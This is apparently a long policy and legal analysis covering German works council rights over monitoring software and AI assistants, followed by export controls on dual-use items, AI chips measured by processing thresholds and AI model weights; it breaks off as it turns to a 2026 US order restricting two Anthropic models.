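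Under the Hamburg decision, an employer that leaves its staff to use private accounts may avoid negotiations, while one that buys company accounts to keep its data under control will probably have to negotiate. This result is odd, but it is consistent if the only concern is surveillance by the employer. As a general check on AI risks, the test misses cases such as an engineer pasting confidential drawings into a private chatbot.

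### What changes with company accounts and assistants

Most of the facts that helped the Hamburg employer do not apply to company accounts. The employer chooses the product, assigns each login to a named employee and usually appoints an administrator. If that administrator can see who used the tool, when, or for what, the employer can access data about identifiable people. Under the Excel and headset rulings, it would not matter that the company bought the accounts to save time. If the contract gives the employer only totals for a large workforce, the case looks more like the headset portal.

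Whether an AI tool reports on individual employees can depend on its settings. The Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2026) criticised "Smart Reports" from the AI company Anthropic, a function announced that year that lets firms analyse how their employees use AI. According to the federation, a firm can see, for example, which uses the software classes as inefficient or private, and under certain settings it can attribute the analysis to individual employees. Sebastian Klocker, the federation's expert on digitalisation, warned that firms could use such tools to monitor and assess staff even if companies stress that the tools are not meant for checking on individuals.

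Austria has its own law on works councils, and the federation is a party to the debate. But under the German test, Klocker's point would be decisive, because it does not matter what the tools are meant for. It is less clear whether a German works council would have a say while the firm has individual reports switched off. The employer could cite the headset ruling, where the court disregarded a possible labelling function, but in that case nobody knew which employee had which headset. Personal logins already link each person to their prompts, and the firm may only have to change a setting to see that link. A court would have good reason to regard that as a real possibility.

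Assistants that search a company's files create a second way to monitor people. Copilot, for example, can draw on emails, documents and meeting minutes. An administrator might check the logs to see how an employee uses the assistant, but a team leader can also ask the assistant which colleague missed the deadline or said little in the last five meetings. Deleting the logs would not prevent this. What the assistant can reveal depends on which files it may open for each user, so an agreement about it has to cover access rights as well as logging.

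This is also why a works council cannot settle the use of such a product permanently. If a vendor updates software the company already has with a function that analyses individuals, the earlier agreement may not cover that function.

### A right to an expert because the system is AI

One provision of the Works Constitution Act applies because a system uses AI, regardless of what it can monitor. Under section 80(3), a works council may bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but it normally has to show that it needs one for its work and must first use the knowledge available inside the company. Since a 2021 reform, an expert counts as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer and the council still have to agree on the person, the subject and the cost.

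The same reform requires employers to inform works councils about plans to use AI in work processes. It also clarifies that a council's rights over guidelines for selecting staff apply when AI draws up the guidelines.

This trigger is based on the technique used, which makes it the first of the three kinds that Schuett distinguishes, and it can apply too broadly or too narrowly. The Act does not define AI. A works council could claim an expert for a spam filter that uses machine learning, while a council faced with a complicated but conventional payroll system has to prove that it needs help. Such errors are easier to accept here than under section 87, because an unnecessary expert costs the employer a fee, whereas an unnecessary right of co-determination can hold up the whole project.

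The two rights can also apply separately. An attendance list in Excel requires the council's agreement but does not automatically give it a right to an expert. When employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, the council has no say under section 87(1) no. 6, but it may still have an automatic right to an expert, because it might have to assess the use of AI to check that the employer complies with laws protecting employees.

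Public-sector staff councils have no equivalent under the federal law. Zöllner (2024) compares the two systems, with a focus on universities and research institutes, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, and reports that the omission surprised some observers, who have called for amendments. Zöllner asks whether it leaves public employees with less protection. It need not, because the federal law gives staff councils a say over fundamentally new working methods, which can include AI even though the law doesn't mention it.

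### The employers' case for a narrower trigger

Employers' associations have long wanted the legislature to confine section 87(1) no. 6 to devices that are really meant for monitoring. They can rely on the ordinary meaning of "intended", since a Facebook page or a spreadsheet is hardly intended for monitoring.

They also object to its breadth. The provision dates from 1972, when a typical monitoring device was a camera or a machine that recorded output. Most office software now stores who did what and when, so a rule written for special equipment covers nearly all equipment. The conditions described above exclude a route planner and an anonymous device log, but not email, calendars, telephone systems or spreadsheets that hold staff data. The Bundesarbeitsgericht refused in 2018 to exempt trivial cases, so only the legislature could introduce such an exemption.

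Frequent updates make the problem worse. A factory could negotiate over a machine once and then run it for years, but a company that subscribes to an AI assistant may receive new functions every few weeks. It may have to go back to the works council each time a function allows a new kind of monitoring, while its competitors abroad can switch the same function on without negotiating.

A rule limited to the employer's purpose would remove most of these negotiations, but as with the subjective reading, it would be hard to prove what management wants and to deal with a later change of mind. The legislature could reduce the second problem by also covering any device the employer actually uses for monitoring. Even then, the duty would begin only after somebody had started looking at the logs, and until then employees would not know whether the logs would be used to monitor them.

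The complaint about updates supports a more modest change, in which the law would exempt new versions that do not extend what the employer can find out about individuals. The capability trigger would remain, but it would apply to the change instead of the whole product. Somebody would still have to compare the versions, and with an AI model that is harder than reading a list of new menu items. A better model may be able to assess employees from data that the old one could only store, even if the menus are the same.

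Not all scholars agree with employers that the provision needs reform. Köllmann, whose thesis defends the Facebook ruling, sees no need for it. Unions want to change the law in the opposite direction from employers. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) calls for new, clear rules on AI, including on co-determination. Its chair, Yasmin Fahimi, says that the way companies introduce AI and organise its use often remains problematic.

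The unions also reject the idea that participation slows innovation. In November 2026, the service sector union ver.di and a research institute for work organisation set out ten joint principles meant to combine the technology's potential with employees' interests, in Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026). This position paper does not measure whether companies that involve their staff introduce AI faster or more successfully.

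### One agreement for many systems

Employers and works councils can avoid much of the repetition under current law by signing a framework agreement that sets general rules for all IT or AI systems. They then only have to settle the details of each product.

The clothing retailer in the headset case did this. Under its 2018 agreement with the company-wide works council, the parties add each new system that requires co-determination as an annex. The later agreement on the headsets was one of these annexes, so the company still had to negotiate the annex but did not have to renegotiate the basic rules.

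Organisations on both sides now offer guidance on such agreements for AI. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, sets out the main elements of a works agreement and notes that AI applications in personnel departments now cover almost every stage of employment. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, advises works councils on framework agreements and describes AI as necessary for strengthening Germany as a place to do business. The publicly funded research project HUMAINE has published an annotated model agreement for companies where the two sides cooperate well and for those where they have tended to clash.

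A framework agreement can sort systems by what they reveal about employees. For instance, the parties could require only a simple notice for software that produces nothing but anonymous totals, and a separate annex for anything that ranks individuals. They could also agree that the company will keep new functions switched off until somebody has checked them. Such terms address the complaint about updates. They also introduce, with the works council's agreement, the threshold of significance that the court would not read into the Act.

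A local works council may be unable to enforce a framework agreement in court, as happened in the route-planner case. Deutsche Post had a 2004 group-wide agreement on processing personal data with IT, and its predecessor had signed another on computer systems in 1997. The local works council could not use either to stop the manager's searches. The regional court held that a council in principle has no right of its own to enforce an agreement that a different employee body has signed. This problem is more likely with agreements that cover a larger area, because a central body is more likely to have signed them.

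### The dispute in 2026

The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) asked the government to keep national additions to a minimum when implementing the EU's AI Act. BDA's *KI im Betrieb* (2024) argues that the Act creates legal uncertainty and warns against "German goldplating", meaning stricter requirements than EU law demands. Co-determination predates the Act by decades, so it is not such an addition. However, an employer introducing a recruitment tool has duties under both co-determination law and the Act.

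In September 2026 the BDA proposed a wider reform of the Works Constitution Act. According to a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung (*Arbeitgeber*), it wants to review existing co-determination rights and set deadlines for reaching agreement. It complains that slow procedures delay necessary changes, such as introducing new work equipment. In especially urgent cases, it wants employers to be able to decide provisionally without the works council's consent or a decision by the conciliation board.

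These proposals mostly concern the duty that follows the trigger. An employer could accept that its new software can monitor staff and still start using it before the negotiations end. That may be sensible if a security flaw forces a company to replace its email system overnight, but it is much less convincing for an AI assistant that the company has spent months choosing. If the harm lies in being exposed to monitoring, as the Bundesarbeitsgericht holds, provisional use causes that harm from the first day. Requiring the employer to keep the monitoring functions switched off in the meantime would help, but only for products that allow it.

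The metalworkers' union answered a day later. Board member André Arenz threatened "bitter resistance" and said that companies with co-determination do better work and are demonstrably better prepared for the future, according to dpa's second report (*IG Metall*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung). The union, too, wants a more modern Act and simpler works council elections, but with stronger rights.

Neither side's quoted statements include figures on how long negotiations over software take or what they cost. BDA president Rainer Dulger spoke of lost orders and delayed digitalisation without saying how much of either was due to works councils. Arenz's claim about performance is also hard to assess. Works councils exist mainly in large companies, which differ from small ones in many other ways, so simply comparing companies with and without councils would not show what the councils contribute.

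Only 7% of establishments have a works council, according to the German Economic Institute (IW), which is close to the employers. These councils represent one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. In the other 93%, an employer can introduce software that ranks its staff without negotiating under section 87, because there is no works council to negotiate with. For most employees, the lack of a works council therefore matters more than the exact meaning of "intended to monitor".

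Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, sees a limit even where works councils exist. Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, writes that councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI for their own workforce, but considers standards above company level indispensable in the medium term. A council can negotiate over who may read a log, but it has little influence on how a vendor in another country designs its model.

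In December 2026 the BDA and the German Trade Union Confederation reached a joint position on the opportunities AI offers the economy but did not agree on the role of co-determination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports.

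## How do export controls combine what an item can do with what it will be used for?

German employers have to negotiate over software that can monitor staff, even if nobody plans to use it for that. Export controls apply a similar rule to items on a government's control list, which are usually there because they reach some technical threshold. Exporters need a licence for these items however harmless the customer may be. They need one for unlisted items only if the items seem destined for a use or user that worries the government, such as a missile programme.

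Both rules concern dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology that can have both civil and military uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) contains both rules for exports from EU countries. The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the American equivalent, the Export Administration Regulations.

### Control lists

The EU regulation defines dual-use items as those that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". An army can use lorries, laptops and boots, so a licence duty based on that definition alone would cover much of world trade. Article 3 therefore requires a licence only for the items listed in Annex I. The EU bases this long list on those agreed by groups of governments such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use items.

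Many entries on export control lists consist of technical specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* cites a US entry for valves that are at least 5 mm in size, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. An exporter can check all three conditions without asking the customer anything.

Other entries depend on what an item is suitable for. In the American rules on missile technology, an item is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for that purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it that way. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is therefore "capable of" working in a guidance system. This test closely resembles the German test of objective suitability, but it applies only within a list of missile-related items, so it cannot cover office software.

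The same rules define the range of a rocket or drone as the maximum its design allows with a full tank, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of the data link. A seller therefore cannot reduce the range that counts under the rules by promising that the customer will keep a drone close to the operator. The German labour court, by contrast, considered how the clothing retailer handed out its headsets.

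An item's capability determines whether the exporter has to apply for a license, and its expected use then has a large influence on the decision. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that the American bureau considers the destination, the end user and the end use when it decides whether to license a listed item. The EU regulation also refers to the intended end use and the risk that somebody will divert the item. A list that covers too much therefore causes delay and paperwork for a harmless exporter, but does not necessarily prevent the sale.

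### Catch-all controls

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that governments struggle to keep lists of controlled items complete when technology changes quickly, and that a product just below a technical threshold can still serve a purpose the rules are meant to prevent. Governments respond with catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of their end use or end user.

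According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States introduced its catch-all controls in the early 1990s. They targeted widely available goods that are useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Article 4 of the EU regulation covers the same weapons, as well as military uses in countries under an arms embargo and parts for illegally exported military equipment.

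Suppose a company sells an ordinary laboratory pump that isn't on any export control list. The company doesn't need a licence to sell the pump to a dairy. If it learns that the buyer wants the pump for a chemical weapons plant, it can no longer simply ship it, even though the pump is the same.

The relevant intention here is the buyer's. The pump maker may only want to sell pumps, but that doesn't exempt it, because the legal test is what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. A provider under the AI Act can influence its system's classification by rewording its own documents, but an exporter has no such control over what the buyer plans to do.

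The difficulty is that exporters may prefer not to know. The EU regulation deals with this by distinguishing three situations, with the same structure in Article 4 and in Article 5, which covers surveillance technology:

| Situation | Required link to a named use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has informed the exporter | The items "are or may be intended" for it | The exporter needs a licence |
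| The exporter is aware | The items "are intended" for it | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| The exporter has grounds for suspicion | The items "are or may be intended" for it | The exporter needs a licence if the member state has adopted such a rule |

The words "may be" allow an authority to require a licence because of a possible use, and the authority may have intelligence that no company could obtain. An exporter acting on its own has to report only an intended use it is aware of, unless national law goes further. The same sale can therefore require a licence in one member state and not in another.

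American law requires more of the exporter. "Knowledge" there includes awareness of a high probability, as CSET explains, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing if the item does go to a prohibited use. Exporters must also resolve warning signs, called red flags, before they ship. The bureau can inform a company, orally or in writing, that a specific transaction needs a licence.

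Governments can also restrict sales to named customers. The bureau's Entity List includes Chinese companies such as the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon. Sales to these companies are restricted because the government has already decided that it does not trust them, regardless of what the item can do or what the shipment is for. Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls* that items of US origin remain subject to end-use and end-user controls even if they are not on the American control list.

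A catch-all control misses any harmful sale where neither the exporter nor the authority knows what the buyer plans to do. Controls on listed items apply whether or not anyone knows of such a plan, so governments keep lists for the items they worry about most.

### "Required" and "specially designed"

Control lists also cover the software, know-how and parts that go into listed products. Few of these have a speed or size that separates the sensitive ones from the rest, so the lists use two terms that are less simple than they sound.

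The first is "required", which limits controls on technology. In American law it means only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. In the bureau's example, a product is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with production technologies A, B and C, and 400 MHz or above by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though nobody could make the faster product without A, B and C.

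In this example the term refers purely to capability, since it covers only what takes a product over the limit. Design purpose matters when the control sets no performance figure for the product. For example, one American entry covers aircraft specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" is then "required", however minor it is, because of the aircraft's purpose.

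The term "specially designed" combines capability and purpose more explicitly. The American definition first covers items that, as a result of their development, have properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function, along with parts and software for use in or with a listed product. It then exempts some of these parts and software, including ordinary screws and anything a company developed for general purposes with no particular product in mind.

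The bureau illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. One list entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A bomb maker could use a garage door opener because it sends a coded signal to another device. But the opener is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually needs. A device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed. The bureau reaches this result by comparing technical properties, without needing to ask what the inventor intended.

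The developer's intentions matter in the second step. A company that claims an exemption because it developed an item for general use has to prove that intention with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Unless another exemption applies, a firm that has lost these documents may have to treat a bracket as controlled even though an identical bracket with the required documents is exempt.

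Documents from an item's development are a sensible way to prove intention, because they predate any dispute over a licence and a new sales brochure cannot alter them. But they show only what the developer wanted, which may have little to do with what the customer wants ten years later. States also differ in how they apply the test. In an analysis of how export control terms might apply to AI models, SIPRI reports that some states interpret "specially designed" software more strictly than others.

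### The 2013 control on intrusion software

A design test fails when people with opposite aims build the same thing. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract or change data or run somebody else's instructions. They were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

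The drafters knew that controlling intrusion software itself would be too broad, so they listed the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it. The entry was meant to cover the spyware company's control centre and not the code on the victim's phone. But they also listed technology for developing intrusion software, so the controls also applied to people who had nothing to do with spyware.

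Security researchers often prove that a program has a flaw by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. They then explain the exploit to the program's maker, who may be in another country. Because an exploit is specially designed to defeat a computer's protection, the explanation could count as controlled technology. Read literally, the rule could require a researcher in Texas to get a licence before warning a software company in Berlin, and attackers could keep using the flaw during the delay.

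The American bureau proposed rules to implement the control in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, many of them highly critical. It did not adopt the proposal, and the US government renegotiated the control with the other members. In December 2017, the members narrowed the software entry from "operation" and "communication" to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The US version took effect only in 2022.

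The phrase "specially designed" did not protect the researchers, because their exploits were designed to break into computers. They needed an exemption based on what the person sharing the information was doing with it. Better measurements of the software would not have helped, since a researcher's exploit and a criminal's can be identical.

The episode does not show that the whole control was a mistake. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) point out that tools for running spyware remain on the EU list, and that exporters need a licence for them even if the customer has a legitimate use. The guidelines also say the controls are not meant to affect the work of security researchers, who need to share information to fix flaws before they become public.

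### Surveillance technology under Article 5

The EU added a catch-all control for surveillance technology in 2021. Article 5 covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. Unlike the military part of Article 4, it applies even without an arms embargo.

Article 4 can apply to any dual-use item, even a pump, but Article 5 applies only to "cyber-surveillance items". The regulation limits these to dual-use items that are "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people and that work by tracking, gathering or examining the data in information or telecommunication systems. An exporter therefore has to examine both the product and the customer.

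The regulation does not define "specially designed", so the European Commission explained the term in its October 2024 guidelines, which the Council also approved. Under the guidelines, the item's technical features must be suitable for covert surveillance and "objectively enable" it. The item must also have been developed mainly for covert surveillance, though that need not be its only possible use.

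The first half of this test resembles the one German labour courts apply. The second half excludes most of the products those courts have covered, such as spreadsheets and shop headsets, because nobody developed them mainly for covert surveillance. The guidelines also exclude products for billing, marketing or network security, and tools that monitor users' traffic, even though somebody might use them to spy.

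Surveillance counts as covert if the people affected cannot objectively expect it. Cameras filming a public square fall outside the definition because they do not take data from an information or telecommunication system. But a complete system that combines cameras with AI or big data technology might fall within it. An exporter therefore sometimes needs to know what the customer will connect a component to before classifying it.

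Facial recognition is the hardest example. The guidelines accept that software for analysing stored video could be a cyber-surveillance item. SIPRI doubts that this would help much in practice, because many of the most worrying systems use footage from visible cameras, so the surveillance is hard to call covert. The guidelines partly address this by saying that surveillance in a public space can count as covert if somebody evaluates the data for purposes that passers-by do not know about. For example, a pedestrian may see the camera but not know that the police are matching faces against a list of protesters. Even then, the exporter could say it developed the software mainly to unlock doors or check passports.

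The test of awareness is also fairly narrow. An exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. Under the guidelines, exporters still have to examine the product's capabilities, the buyer and the likely use, and watch for red flags such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, reports of misuse of a similar product, or a buyer with close ties to a government known for repression.

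A product's capability helps determine whether it is a cyber-surveillance item, and the exporter must then consider what it could do if misused. But even when the product is dangerous, the exporter has a duty to notify only if it has also found facts about the particular sale that show an intended misuse.

SIPRI reported in October 2024 that exporters and authorities had made only limited use of Article 5. It thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand how to apply it. Companies had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines did not include them. Low use could also mean that few unlisted products meet both conditions, or that exporters are not checking carefully. Regulators could not distinguish between these explanations from the number of notifications alone.

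A more basic problem is that the guidelines' definition requires surveillance to be a product's main purpose. SIPRI observes that the EU's list contains surveillance tools made specifically for police and intelligence agencies, but no technology with wide civilian uses, because governments feared disrupting legitimate trade. A catch-all control could fill this gap by restricting ordinary products only when the customer is dangerous, but the main-purpose requirement leaves much of the gap open. If a company knows that a secret police force will use its network security software to identify dissidents, Article 5 may not apply, because the company developed the software for something else.

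### Computer speed limits in the 1990s

A number on a control list is easier to apply than a phrase like "specially designed", but it can go out of date within a few years, as the United States learned with computers. In the 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996, exports to a group of countries that included China, India and Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military customers and above 7,000 for civilian ones, so the rule combined capability with the end user.

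Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple used the export limits to advertise its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices, as a supercomputer. The government raised the limits repeatedly, and by 2002 the limit for the same group of countries was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

In 2006 the bureau replaced the unit with adjusted peak performance, which is based on how fast a computer adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits. The limit was first set at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor) and has since risen to 70.

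Whether these increases made sense depends on what the limit was for. A calculation for designing a nuclear weapon that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 needed no more in 2002, so raising the limit meant giving up on keeping such calculations out of reach. The government did so because it could not control machines that any shop sold. But if the aim was to keep rivals some years behind, the limit had to rise with the market, since a fixed one would eventually have covered games consoles.

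The American controls on AI chips are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Allen and Goldston quote Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, who said in 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. A threshold with that aim needs regular revision even if officials chose the original number well.

### Calculating the threshold for an AI chip

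In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models. Regulators estimated a chip's usefulness for AI by multiplying its speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The rules now call this figure total processing performance, or TPP.

Nvidia's A100, a chip for data centres, can carry out 312 trillion operations per second on numbers that are 16 bits long. Its TPP is therefore:

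312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit was 4,800, so the A100 exceeded it by 4%.

The formula includes the number of bits because many chips work faster on shorter numbers. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts, so a manufacturer cannot lower the TPP by quoting a different precision. The rules also use the chip's speed on ordinary ("dense") data, not the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros that the chip can skip.

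Under its second condition, the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100 reached exactly 600. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a chip with a slow connection should be less useful to them.

Nvidia then produced the A800 for the Chinese market. It calculated as fast as the A100, so its TPP was still 4,992, but it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, and the A800 met only one, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence under this entry. Nvidia did the same with a newer chip, the H800.

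The slower connection mattered less than the drafters had assumed. Allen and Goldston report that the bureau concluded such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and the model's performance surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day. DeepSeek's engineers may have worked around the slower connection, so R1 does not prove that it made no difference. But the rule had failed to keep this kind of capability out of reach, as it was meant to do.

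In October 2023 the bureau removed the condition about connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own and the rule now covered the A800 and H800. To stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones, the bureau added a test of performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its density is 5.92 or more.

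The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A chip with half the A100's TPP and half its area would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.04, so it would still need a licence. A further category covers chips with somewhat lower figures.

Intended use matters even here. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, mainly to avoid restricting video game graphics cards. The rule can therefore treat two chips with the same speed and density differently, depending on how the manufacturer markets them.

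Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits, with a TPP of about 2,370. But it had very fast memory, which is valuable for running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government informed Nvidia that it still needed a licence for the H20. The power to impose a licence requirement by informing an individual exporter let the government close a gap in the list without first writing a new threshold.

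### The chip rules in 2026

Memory speed became part of the published policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or Macau. But the bureau now decides case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse, if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

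The new ceiling is more than four times the old limit, and it fits two products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, which is 1% below the ceiling. The legal news site JD Supra reports that President Trump had already announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of both chips to China in return for a 25% fee. This order suggests that officials chose the products first and then found numbers to match. The 21,000 figure should therefore not be read as an estimate of when a chip becomes dangerous.

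The January rule also sets conditions on quantity and use. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm their performance, so the bureau need not rely on the manufacturer's data sheet.

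Remote access was a weakness of the whole system, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in a data centre in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a further rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

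The rule applies to advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned recipients, because the bureau sees a risk of diversion. The law firm reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

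EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data centre access at a TPP of 12 million. No single chip comes close to that, so the figure must be a combined total for many chips, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. A combined total avoids a weakness of the old computer limits, which a buyer could get around by linking many smaller machines.

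Lawyers call this rule an end-use control, but it depends largely on who the customer is. If a Chinese retailer rented enough chips, the rule would cover it as it would a weapons laboratory, even if the retailer used them only to forecast demand. The bureau can consider that difference when it decides on the licence. A rule that applied only to military projects would exempt the retailer, but the data centre's operator would then have to find out what its customers were computing, which it may have no reliable way to do.

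## Do export controls reach AI models themselves?

The American chip rules restrict who can buy or rent the hardware for training a large AI model, but a finished model is much easier to move than a data centre. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a developer can copy to another country over the internet. The developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people abroad use the model remotely. Legislators wrote most export control rules for goods, blueprints and ordinary software, so it is often unclear whether either practice requires a licence.

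### Algorithms, training data and trained models

Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI in 2026, applied the existing export control tests to each part of an AI system. Authorities can treat these parts as software or as technology, which in export law means specific information such as plans, formulae and technical data. Software that no list entry describes can still need a licence if it was specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed item.

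General learning algorithms will usually fail the "required" test for technology. Developers can use the same algorithm to train a model that finds tumours in scans and one that steers a missile, so the algorithm is not peculiarly responsible for the missile's accuracy. It resembles production technologies A, B and C in the American 400 MHz example. Brockmann also expects such algorithms to fail the test in most cases, even if the finished model needs a licence.

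Training data can reveal more about purpose. Unsorted photographs of ships could be useful to a port authority or a navy. But to train a useful model, someone normally has to select, structure and label the pictures, and those choices reflect what the model is supposed to do. Labels that mark each warship's class and weakest point strongly suggest a military purpose.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised data set. A general vision model would probably fall outside the controls, but a version fine-tuned on the warship pictures could count as specially designed for a listed guidance system. Brockmann notes that many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes such cases easier to classify.

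This method helps least with general-purpose models. An army can build an off-the-shelf language model into a command system, and nothing in the model's training will show it. A catch-all control may apply if the exporter knows about the project, but the usual military catch-all covers only destinations under an arms embargo. Brockmann accepts that governments could not control every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

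Many models also benefit from exemptions for public information. Software that anyone can obtain without restriction, and technology in the public domain, generally need no licence. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so these exemptions can cover the models however capable they are. Exempting a physics textbook is sensible because requiring a licence would burden honest readers without keeping the book from anyone else. Requiring one for a model that is already public would be just as futile, but a hostile government that downloads the model gets a working tool as well as information.

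Even where a licence requirement clearly applies, authorities may not notice a breach. Customs officers can inspect physical goods, but proving an illegal transfer of model weights may take an audit with digital forensics. Brockmann suggests that governments publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and that they add particular AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists with technical parameters. A list entry would avoid the dispute under the EU's Article 5 about whether surveillance by visible cameras is covert. Governments would still have to set parameters that exclude the facial recognition software used to unlock phones.

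### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the United States tried a proxy threshold instead. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the American control list as entry 4E091. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that the entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and officials would have presumed refusal for all but a list of friendly countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada.

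The rule did not apply to open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if their training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Guarding a model does little good if foreigners can download a better one. The exemption would have loosened the control automatically as open-weight models improved, whereas the government had to keep raising its old limits on computer speed. But someone would have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, which cannot be determined from a count of training operations.

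The drafters also considered customers who might have a model trained in the United States and then take it abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new red flag for American cloud providers. Providers were to watch for possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and handed over the weights.

Companies never had to comply. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The law firm Pillsbury points out that companies were left to judge the risk of non-compliance for themselves, because a press release about a planned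 rescission does not repeal the rule.

The formal repeal came eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, as part of the new restrictions on remote access to chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

No new entry for weights replaced it. The bureau's May 2025 guidance dealt with chips, and the November rule deals with computing power. The bureau did add a use-based exception to that rule for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It believes these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

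### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

Between the announcement and the formal repeal, the Commerce Department restricted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using a compute threshold. The American developer Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

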